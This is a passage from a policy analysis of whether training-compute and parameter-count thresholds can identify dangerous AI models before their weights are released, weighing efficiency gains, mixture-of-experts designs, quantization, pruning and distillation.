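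*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, gives a simpler defence of compute thresholds. It concedes that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but says that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. If a new danger first appears in the most advanced models, a regulator can find it by examining the largest training runs.

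### Hooker's critique

Hooker mainly argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed compute threshold. Falcon 180B, released in 2023 with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has less than a twentieth as many. Aya 23 8B also beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Better data, better training methods and further training after the main run all improve what a model can do for a given amount of compute. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

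These comparisons are mostly about parameter count, and some of them are weaker when compute is considered. BLOOM's developers trained it on only about 366 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama-3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice as much, because Meta trained it on far more text. A small model that beats BLOOM can therefore have used more compute. The Falcon example is stronger because Falcon had 3.5 trillion training tokens and took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as the small Llama model that beat it.

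Hooker also objects that governments have not specified what to count. A company may combine several models that it trained separately, or continue training a model that another company released. The second case is common with open weights, and the company that continues the training may not know how much compute the first one used. She also notes that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and that no model released by 2024 exceeded 10^26. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok-3 became the first to do so in February 2025, and the trend implied about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

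Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents much of the same evidence to policymakers. It isn't independent confirmation, because it draws on the essay by Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab. Cohere also trains models, so it had a commercial interest in the rules. The paper's main new argument is that risk depends on where people use a model, just as the danger of a given wattage depends on whether it powers a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. Cohere and Hooker both point out that safety training can make one model less risky than another with the same compute.

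A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot choose where people will use the model, so it has to consider dangerous settings as well as safe ones. Safety training also reduces risk less when users can remove it. Two models with equal training compute but different safety training may therefore differ less in risk after an open release than they would behind a company's service.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about how existing rules use compute thresholds, which is mainly to pick out models for closer examination. They expect the link between compute and risk to weaken, but gradually enough for regulators to adjust. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes the strength of this reply depend on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. If the developer has to register with the government, a mistake leads to some unnecessary paperwork. For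 a rule that prevents a company from deploying a model, the paper calls for careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that can change over time. A ban on publishing weights is the second kind of rule, so this defence of compute thresholds doesn't extend to it.

### How closely scores follow compute

The two sides partly address different questions. Hooker compares small models with larger, often older ones, while Transformer compares the best models with everything else available at the time. A large dataset suggests that both observations are right.

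Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They calculated training compute with the 6ND formula and used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. They estimated how much of the variation in scores came from compute, general progress over time, the developer, and factors specific to each model.

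Training compute explained 32% of the variation in performance across all 809 models and about 45% among the major developers. It accounted for 80–90% of the performance of frontier models. On average, a tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 69%.

One weakness of the frontier figure is that it comes largely from breaking down the scores of two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and OpenAI has never published the size or training data of GPT-4.5. Any correlation between benchmark scores and compute figures that Epoch inferred from benchmark scores will also be partly circular.

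The most important result for a release rule is how much models from the same developer vary in efficiency. After allowing for release date and compute, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times more out of their compute than those at the 10th. A model trained with 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below every general threshold in force, could then match the score of one trained with 10^26, the American threshold. On a test of difficult mathematics the spread was 186-fold, so compute predicted that skill even less well than it predicted general knowledge.

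Epoch AI judged DeepSeek-V3 the best open pre-trained model at its release in December 2024, though it was trained with a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best. A training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover Llama 3 but not DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek-V3 is the better model.

Epoch AI's more recent work supports the same conclusion. It found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The gap in compute appears much larger. Grok-3 had already used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in early 2025, about 13 times the highest estimate for a Chinese model on Epoch's mid-2025 list. Companies with little compute have a strong reason to use it efficiently, and Epoch AI notes that in one year Anthropic spent more than ten times as much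 on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Even with a perfect forecast of a model's average ability, a regulator would still be uncertain about its particular abilities. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index, but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. In October 2026, Epoch estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones on cyber abilities. In May, it had found a gap of four months for general ability. Some of the difference may be because the two estimates were made at different times.

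### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

The 6ND formula covers pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers now add long periods of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Much of this stage's compute goes into producing the attempts.

One can extend the formula to include training a model on its own attempts at problems. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations to generate a token and about 6N to train on it. If Meta had Llama 3.1 405B write a trillion tokens of attempts and then trained it on all of them, that would take 8 × 405 billion × 1 trillion, or about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 9% of the pre-training total. The calculation would be different for a developer that discards failed attempts or uses a second model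 as the grader.

The EU and California count reinforcement-learning compute towards their thresholds, so a long reinforcement-learning run can push a model over them. It is harder to establish what the combined total predicts. Heim and Koessler leave later training out partly because established scaling laws relate ability to pre-training compute alone. A FLOP spent on reinforcement learning may improve a model's programming far more than a FLOP of pre-training would, but barely improve its knowledge of history. Epoch would not infer the compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3, two early models trained with reinforcement learning in this way, from their scores because it found that the relationship between compute and scores was too different.

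*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* summarises Moonshot's view that over the past two years open models advanced quickly in reinforcement learning and in using compute at run time, but barely grew in size and data, with most staying at around a trillion parameters. If Moonshot is right, a measure dominated by pre-training tracks the part of their development that changed least.

### Compute spent when the model runs

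Training compute is fixed when training ends, but a user can still improve the results by using more compute on each question. The model can reason for longer, look things up, or try many times and keep the best answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that no current threshold counts any of this.

Generating answers takes far less compute than training. At two operations per parameter for each token, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10^14 FLOP to write a thousand-token answer. Ten thousand such answers take about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a four-millionth of what Meta used to train the model.

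Repeated attempts can still make a big difference. If a model succeeds at a task once in a hundred tries, and the tries are independent, a hundred tries give a 63% chance of at least one success and five hundred give over 99%. This helps only if the user can tell which attempt worked. That is often easy for a software exploit, because a program can run it and check the result, but much harder for a biological protocol, which somebody has to test in a laboratory. So the same extra compute probably adds more to cyber risk than to biological risk.

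More running compute does not always improve results. A model that never succeeds at a task gains nothing from more attempts, and some methods stop helping after a while. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) expresses doubt that a model at the level of GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times more running compute without substantial research into how to do so. But it also argues that running compute could make training-compute thresholds unworkable, because it may lift a model below the threshold to the level of those above it. Counting running compute toward the threshold would be awkward because the total would depend on how each person uses the model.

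The company that runs a closed model decides how long the model may reason and how many requests a customer can make, and it can investigate an account that sends ten thousand versions of the same question. Once the weights are public, each user decides how much compute to use and can combine the model with any software or method, including those invented after release. Users can also do more reinforcement learning to improve the specific ability the developer was worried about.

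In October 2026, a report in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described how GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users as updates. The model produced exploits for six releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release, which many individuals could afford.

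The same budget also goes further each year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power behind it grew 2.6-fold. If a developer tests a model before release with as much running compute as an attacker could afford at the time, that amount will be too little to represent an attacker a few years later, even though the model's training compute hasn't changed.

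## How fast does a fixed compute threshold go out of date?

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer obtains per unit of training compute, and it rises as training methods and data improve. If it rises by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take

C(t) = 10^26 / g^t

after t years. That falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 once g^t exceeds 10, which takes 1/log10(g) years. If g is 3, it takes about 2.1 years.

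The EU AI Act took effect in August 2024, and its threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. If training efficiency improves threefold each year, a developer could by December 2026 use about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to match a model that took 10^25 FLOP in August 2024. At a sixfold yearly gain, 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough. The result depends heavily on the yearly gain, g, and published estimates of g range from about 2 to 60.

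### Estimates from past models

The most cited estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers only the pre-training of models from 2012 to 2023. Training compute in FLOP is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so the paper estimated how fast the parameters and data needed for the same performance each fell, and added the two rates. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3.

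This method assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on some of these estimates, calls the assumption clearly false and cites a critic who argues that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The estimate also covers only the period before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Another estimate, from 2025, is that switching to reasoning models reduces the pre-training compute needed by about a factor of ten. That alone would bring a capability from the American threshold down to the European one.

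Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a different method. They first combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. On this scale a model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. They then related a model's capability, K, to its training compute, F:

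K = k ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. Meta trained the models within each of three Llama families with the same methods and data, so k could be estimated by comparing models of different sizes in the same family. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

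The weak point is k, which is estimated from only 12 models. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives a yearly factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Extra compute seemed to help less in the Llama 3.1 family, which leaves more of the overall progress to be explained by better methods. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and trust the Llama 3.1 figure less. Their full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

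### The rate of catching up

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the AI safety organisation MIRI. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The median line showed the compute needed falling 16-fold a year. An average across the scores, weighted by the author's judgment, showed it falling about 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60.

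In one of the post's examples, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to a 40-fold efficiency gain in a year. In a more extreme case, xAI's Grok-3 was the first model in the data to score 45 on the index, and seven months later DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored about 66. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok-3. That puts it below both the American and the European thresholds, which Grok-3 exceeds.

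Grok-3 may be a misleading starting point, though. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that xAI is widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. OpenAI's o1 probably reached the same level earlier and with less compute, but there is no good public estimate of how much. When the author removed Grok-3 and Llama 3.1 405B from the data, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

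Other biases are harder to remove. Newer models may do better partly because their developers trained them for these benchmarks, or because the questions leaked into the training data. Many also reason for longer, so they use more compute when they run. The author estimates a factor of 20 overall, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Even a sceptical commenter expected the compute needed to match DeepSeek's score to fall about 13-fold over the following year.

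A release rule should probably assume a rate closer to these catch-up rates than to the threefold figure. The rule is meant to identify models with a certain ability, and the risk is the same whether a developer achieved that ability through a better architecture, better data or distillation from a stronger model. But all these rates come from general benchmarks, and the compute needed for a dangerous ability such as designing a pathogen may fall faster or slower.

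### Whether small developers gain as much

These calculations all assume g is the same at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without improvements from the past decade. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten at small scale. The biggest change was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the transformers used now, and its benefit grew with compute. Transformers were about 8 times more efficient than LSTMs at a modest level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a higher one.

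Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute of 2023 models and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to transformers and a better balance between parameters and training data, both of which help more at larger scale. A developer with only 10^16 FLOP would have gained perhaps 20-fold over the same period. The evidence for these estimates is thin, because the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude.

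If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a rate measured over the past decade is a poor guide to how fast the compute needed to reproduce today's models will fall. They illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

Better training data may explain some of the faster estimates. Epoch AI notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the newer model about a million times more efficient, which seems like more than changes in architecture could explain. The author thinks much of the gain comes from cleaner and partly synthetic training data, and guesses that efficiency improves tenfold a year once all training is included.

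| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Range | Years until 10^26 becomes 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training methods, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | Not given as a yearly range | 3.1 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3 | 1.8 to 6.4 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models, mostly pre-training | 6 | 1 to 50 | 1.3 |
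| Epoch AI, author's guess | All training | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1.0 |
| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 | 2 to 200 for the overall view | 0.8 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60 | As above | 0.6 |

### Wider access and a moving frontier

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to separate two effects of falling costs, adapting a distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a developer who spends the same amount as before gets a better model.

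Cheaper hardware adds to both effects. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, matching the results of a 10^26 FLOP run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $900,000 in 2027. The run would need only about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP because of the algorithmic gain, while cheaper hardware would let more developers afford it without changing the FLOP count.

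The largest developers benefit from the same improvements and also spend more each year, so they usually reach new capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in these developers' models and then spread. They suggest that governments use the time in between to prepare, for example by using the stronger models to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Publishing a model's weights shortens that time, because other people can then use the capability without paying to train a model.

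Open-weight models already trail closed models by only about four months in general ability, according to Epoch AI's measurements. Ordinary algorithmic progress would not save much compute in that time. If progress cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 16 per year, a developer matching a closed model four months later would still need 40% of the compute used to train it. At a factor of 3 per year, the developer would need 69%.

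Yet many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and, by the estimates ChinaTalk cites, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. If both sets of estimates are right, the American threshold already misses open-weight models that are only months behind the frontier. Their developers must have closed most of the gap by means other than more compute, such as greater efficiency or distillation.

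### More models above each line

Growing budgets push more models above a fixed threshold, even as efficient models fall below it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the world's total computing power for AI, assigned 30–40% of it to training models for release, and divided that among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their central forecast for models above 10^25 FLOP was 77 by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306 for 2028. For models above 10^26 FLOP, it was 24 by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148 for 2028.

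Their method reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they had fitted it to data from those same years. The forecasts also aren't direct counts of the models a law would cover, because they include models that a company might offer only in China and leave out modified versions that European rules could cover.

The two trends make both kinds of error more common. By 2028, a threshold of 10^26 could cover dozens of models that are ordinary for their time and miss smaller models with all the capabilities that worried legislators in 2024.

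### Lowering, raising or indexing the threshold

The direct response to rising efficiency is to lower the threshold at the same rate. If efficiency rises threefold a year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. But a lower threshold would cover more developers, eventually including universities and start-ups. In Kumar and Manning's data for 2023, four models were above 10^25 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. The true increase is probably steeper, because their database leaves out many small models.

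Heim and Koessler treat the efficiency gain as an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall. A capability can become less dangerous over time, for instance if defenders fix the software it could be used to attack, which leaves less reason to keep lowering the threshold to catch models that have it.

A regulator might also have good reason to raise the threshold. If it set the threshold low because nobody knew what models just above it could do, and later tests show those models to be harmless, continuing to regulate them wastes effort. Heim and Koessler expect precautionary thresholds to rise for this reason.

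A threshold could instead be set in "effective compute", which multiplies training compute by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP using methods ten times as efficient as those at the reference date would count as 10^26. But a regulator would have to choose a test for measuring the gain, and a developer would have to reveal a good deal about its methods for anyone to check the result. Heim and Koessler recommend that companies use the measure internally and that regulators not use it for now.

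A relative threshold, such as one covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, rises automatically as training runs grow. In Kumar and Manning's central forecast, 14 to 16 new models a year would meet that condition from 2025 to 2028, so the regulator's workload would stay roughly constant. But the regulator would need to know the compute used in the largest run, which developers often keep secret.

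A relative threshold has a more serious flaw for release decisions, because it can stop covering a model that could still do just as much harm. When Grok-3 came out, a threshold at a tenth of its estimated compute would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, the threshold would reach 7.4 × 10^26 two years later, and an exact copy of Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, would be exempt. China's proposed top-ten condition has the same flaw.

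Both the EU and the 2023 American order set a fixed compute threshold and gave officials the power to change it. How well this works depends on how often they use that power. If they update the threshold every two years, the compute needed for a given capability falls ninefold between updates at a threefold yearly efficiency gain, and 256-fold at a 16-fold gain. If they update it every three months, the compute needed falls only twofold even at the 16-fold rate. Heim and Koessler suggested reviewing the American threshold at least every couple of months, far more often than most legislation is revised.

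### Why release and the frontier need different numbers

A reviewer also has to know the threshold's purpose, which the EU Act leaves ambiguous. Heim and Koessler read its definition of high-impact capabilities to mean that the threshold should follow the frontier, which would mean raising it as training runs grow. But Article 51(3) requires the Commission to take account of algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower it. The article also mentions hardware efficiency, which makes a run cheaper without making a model of a given FLOP count more capable.

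The conflict comes from using one threshold for two purposes. A frontier threshold is meant to find models that may do something new, so it has to rise as the largest training runs grow. A release threshold has to fall as a particular dangerous ability takes less compute, because it is meant to find any model with that ability. Suppose both thresholds start at 10^26 FLOP, the largest runs grow fourfold a year, and the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After two years, the frontier threshold should be 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP and the release threshold 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 144 times lower.

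A regulator can stop lowering the release threshold for a given ability, or raise it, once somebody has published a model with that ability or defences have improved enough. Defences are more likely to improve enough in software, where a developer can issue a patch, than in biology, where Pilz and colleagues warn that attackers may keep the advantage even when defenders have better models. A threshold for biological risks might therefore have to keep falling long after one for cyber risks had stopped.

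## What does parameter count add?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters from the file, but can't check its training compute that way. The file consists of large tables of numbers, and the parameter count is the total number of entries in them. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) calculates this total for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The model's first table, which turns each token into numbers the model can work with, has 129,280 rows and 7,168 columns, or about 927 million parameters. All the tables together contain 671 billion.

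Before release, a regulator would still depend on the number the developer declares. But a false parameter count would be discovered the day the company published the weights, unlike a false compute figure, which might never be discovered. A company that retrains another developer's open-weight model also knows the model's parameter count, even if the original developer never disclosed the training compute.

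Parameter count also determines how much memory a computer needs to hold the model:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

At 16 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 1.34 terabytes. They would fill the memory of 17 NVIDIA H800s, the 80-gigabyte chips DeepSeek runs the model on. Someone with only a home computer therefore cannot run a model this large.

If two models have the same dangerous ability, the smaller one is worse to release because more people can run it. But a release rule based on parameter count would catch the larger one.

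### Total and active parameters

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, so its total and active counts are far apart. In most of its layers, the main processing block is split into 256 smaller blocks, the experts, plus one shared expert that handles every token. DeepSeek (2024) describes how a router scores the 256 experts for each token and picks those with the highest scores. In DeepSeek-V3 it picks eight, as *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) notes. The layer then adds up the results:

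output = u + S(u) + g1·E1(u) + … + g8·E8(u)

Here u is the layer's input for that token, S is the shared expert, and E1 to E8 are the chosen experts. The weights g1 to g8 come from the router's scores and add up to 1. The router may choose a different eight experts for the next token.

Each expert has about 44 million parameters. One layer therefore holds about 11.3 billion parameters in its experts, and a token uses roughly 0.4 billion of them. Over the whole model, a token uses 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters.

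Only the active parameters count towards training compute. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The estimate is therefore 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a third of the EU threshold and about 3% of the American one. If every token had used all 671 billion parameters, the total would have been about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has fewer parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but took more than 11 times as much compute to train, because it uses all of them for every token.

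Newer models have become larger and sparser. According to Moonshot AI's model card, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, and sends each token to 16 of 896 experts. Alibaba's Qwen team reports 2.4 trillion total and 95 billion active parameters for Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The table shows how many training tokens each model would need to reach 10^26 FLOP, excluding reinforcement learning.

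| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 41 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 450 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 175 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 160 trillion |

The EU threshold takes a tenth as many tokens, or about 16 trillion for Kimi K3.

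### Models on either side of two trillion

ChinaTalk argues that this makes total parameters a much better proxy than compute for the strongest Chinese models. Chinese developers are short of chips, so they often build models with many parameters and use only a few for each token. Their compute totals then make the models look weaker than they are. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models above the two-trillion line in China's draft export rules:

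- Moonshot's Kimi K3;
- Baidu's ERNIE 5.0;
- Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max;
- Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

The last two are largely the same model, since Alibaba built Qwen3.8-Max on Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B and added features such as vision.

Kimi K3 is good evidence for ChinaTalk's argument. The Wire China (2026) reports that within a day of its release in July, the model displaced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard. Yet by Epoch AI's estimates, a compute trigger at 10^26 FLOP would have missed Kimi K3.

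However, the Chinese line would not cover Kimi K3's weights, because the draft excludes technology that is already public. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter weights are also public. The line will matter more for the successors to these models. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

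ChinaTalk found no model above two trillion parameters from DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi or Z.ai, although each has one near or above one trillion. The parameter line would therefore not cover DeepSeek's models or Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. The draft's separate top-ten condition might still cover some of these models.

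Benchmark scores show how uneven the advantage of a larger model can be. In Moonshot's own comparison, Kimi K3 scored 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 91.2. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, the scores were 42 and 13. A trigger between the two models would separate them sensibly if the concern were long programming projects, but much less so if it were scientific knowledge. (Moonshot chose the tests, and the models also differ in much besides size.)

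A developer can also design a model to stay below the threshold, as ChinaTalk points out. The dimensions on Kimi K3's model card imply that its experts hold about 2.7 trillion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. With 600 experts in each layer instead of 896, the model would have about 1.9 trillion parameters. Each token would still use 104 billion of them, so training on the same text would take the same compute. The smaller model would probably be somewhat worse, but nobody outside Moonshot can say by how much.

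### Capability per parameter

The main evidence against counting parameters is how quickly small models have caught up with larger, older ones. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this with what they call capability density:

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same scores. A 4-billion-parameter model that matches the scores of a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 12/4, or 3.

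To find the effective parameters, Xiao and colleagues trained small reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, on varying amounts of text. They fitted a curve relating parameters and training tokens to the models' loss on benchmark answers. They used stronger models to fit a second curve, relating loss to score, because the smallest models mostly guess on the benchmarks. They could then convert any model's score to a loss and calculate how large a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would have to be to reach that loss.

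They applied the method to 29 open-weight models, using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The highest density doubled about every 95 days. Llama-1, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B, a Google model from 2024, reached about 3. At Llama-1's density, a model with 65 billion parameters has fewer than 6.5 billion effective parameters, while Gemma-2-9B has about 27 billion effective parameters from about 9 billion actual ones. A later version covered 51 models up to April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

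If density kept doubling every 3.5 months, a model could match today's two-trillion-parameter models with about 185 billion parameters in a year and about 17 billion in two. That extrapolation is shaky because the largest reference model had fewer than a billion parameters and the densest models were small. Llama 3.1 405B scored high but was less dense. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may also have trained on material resembling the benchmarks. Several members of Xiao's team work at ModelBest, which helped develop the MiniCPM family of small models, so they had an interest in showing that small models do well.

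Even if density grows at a slower rate, a parameter trigger can go out of date faster than a compute trigger. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to more and better training data. Meta trained Llama-1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on about 15 trillion. When a developer halves a model's parameters and doubles its training tokens, estimated training compute (6ND) stays the same. A compute trigger would therefore treat the two models alike, but a parameter trigger might apply only to the larger one.

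### Knowledge that does not compress

Small models have caught up less in factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests models with 1,400 questions about facts they cannot work out by reasoning, such as the year a particular museum was founded. The facts range from famous to very obscure. Across 93 open-weight models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation.

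Li then checked whether newer models scored higher on knowledge than older ones of the same size. If knowledge had followed the densing law, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy and active parameters only 41%. So if a rule uses size as a proxy for knowledge, it should count total parameters.

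This makes parameter count easier to justify as a criterion for dangers that depend on remembering obscure facts, perhaps including some in biology, than for those that depend on skill, such as finding software flaws. Li did not test dangerous knowledge, though. A developer can leave such knowledge out of the training data of a very large model, or concentrate it in a small one. A user can also connect a small model to a search engine, which helps with any fact available online.

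The relationship is also too imprecise to set an exact cutoff. When Li estimated model size from accuracy, the 90% prediction interval ran from about a third of the estimate to about three times it. A model estimated at two trillion parameters could have anywhere from about 700 billion to 6 trillion.

### Fewer bits and fewer parameters

Developers and users can shrink a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for the weights to a quarter but doesn't change the parameter count. NVIDIA (2026) lists its 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8 at the same 2.4 trillion parameters as the original. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up nearly the same space at 16 bits, although Kimi K3 has four times as many parameters.

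Compression would therefore make a threshold in gigabytes easy to avoid, but it would not affect a threshold in parameters. It does change who can use the model, however. vLLM is a program for running models, and its set-up guide, *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, gives a default set-up of 16 chips across two machines and lists a 4-bit version that runs on eight. Someone without a data centre could rent eight chips for a few hours.

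Pruning deletes parameters, so it lowers the count. Xiao and colleagues compared several original models with versions that developers had shrunk by pruning or distillation (training on a larger model's outputs). Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. The others had lost a larger share of their effective parameters than of their actual ones, perhaps because the developers had not trained them enough afterwards.

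That result suggests that drastic pruning is a poor way to preserve ability, but a developer just above a threshold needs only a small cut to get below it. Suppose the part of a model's loss that depends on size falls with N^(−0.3), where N is the number of parameters. Cutting a model from 2.2 trillion parameters to just under 2 trillion would then raise that part of the loss by about 3%, if pruning did no other damage. The model would leave the restricted category with most of its ability intact.

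### Size as an additional trigger

Parameter count is most useful alongside a compute trigger, so that crossing either threshold leads to testing. Such a rule would have selected Kimi K3, which a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone would have missed. It would also select some large but mediocre models, whose developers would have to pay for the tests. The rule has to specify total parameters, because Kimi K3 has only 104 billion active parameters and a threshold of two trillion active parameters would select no model on ChinaTalk's list.

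If size is a necessary condition, as in the 2023 American order with its "tens of billions" of parameters, a small model is exempt even if it meets every other criterion for danger. More dangerous models become exempt as developers fit more ability into fewer parameters. The same problem arises if a regulator treats a low parameter count as permission to publish. A two-trillion-parameter limit would have allowed the release of GLM-5.3, and the people using it to write exploits would have needed less hardware than for Kimi K3.

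## Can distillation carry frontier capability below a threshold?

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. With a small training run, the student can pick up abilities that the teacher needed an enormous one to develop. A rule that counts only the student's compute may therefore exempt a model that is stronger than is typical for its FLOP total. The problem is more serious the more ability carries over.

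### Learning from probabilities and from text

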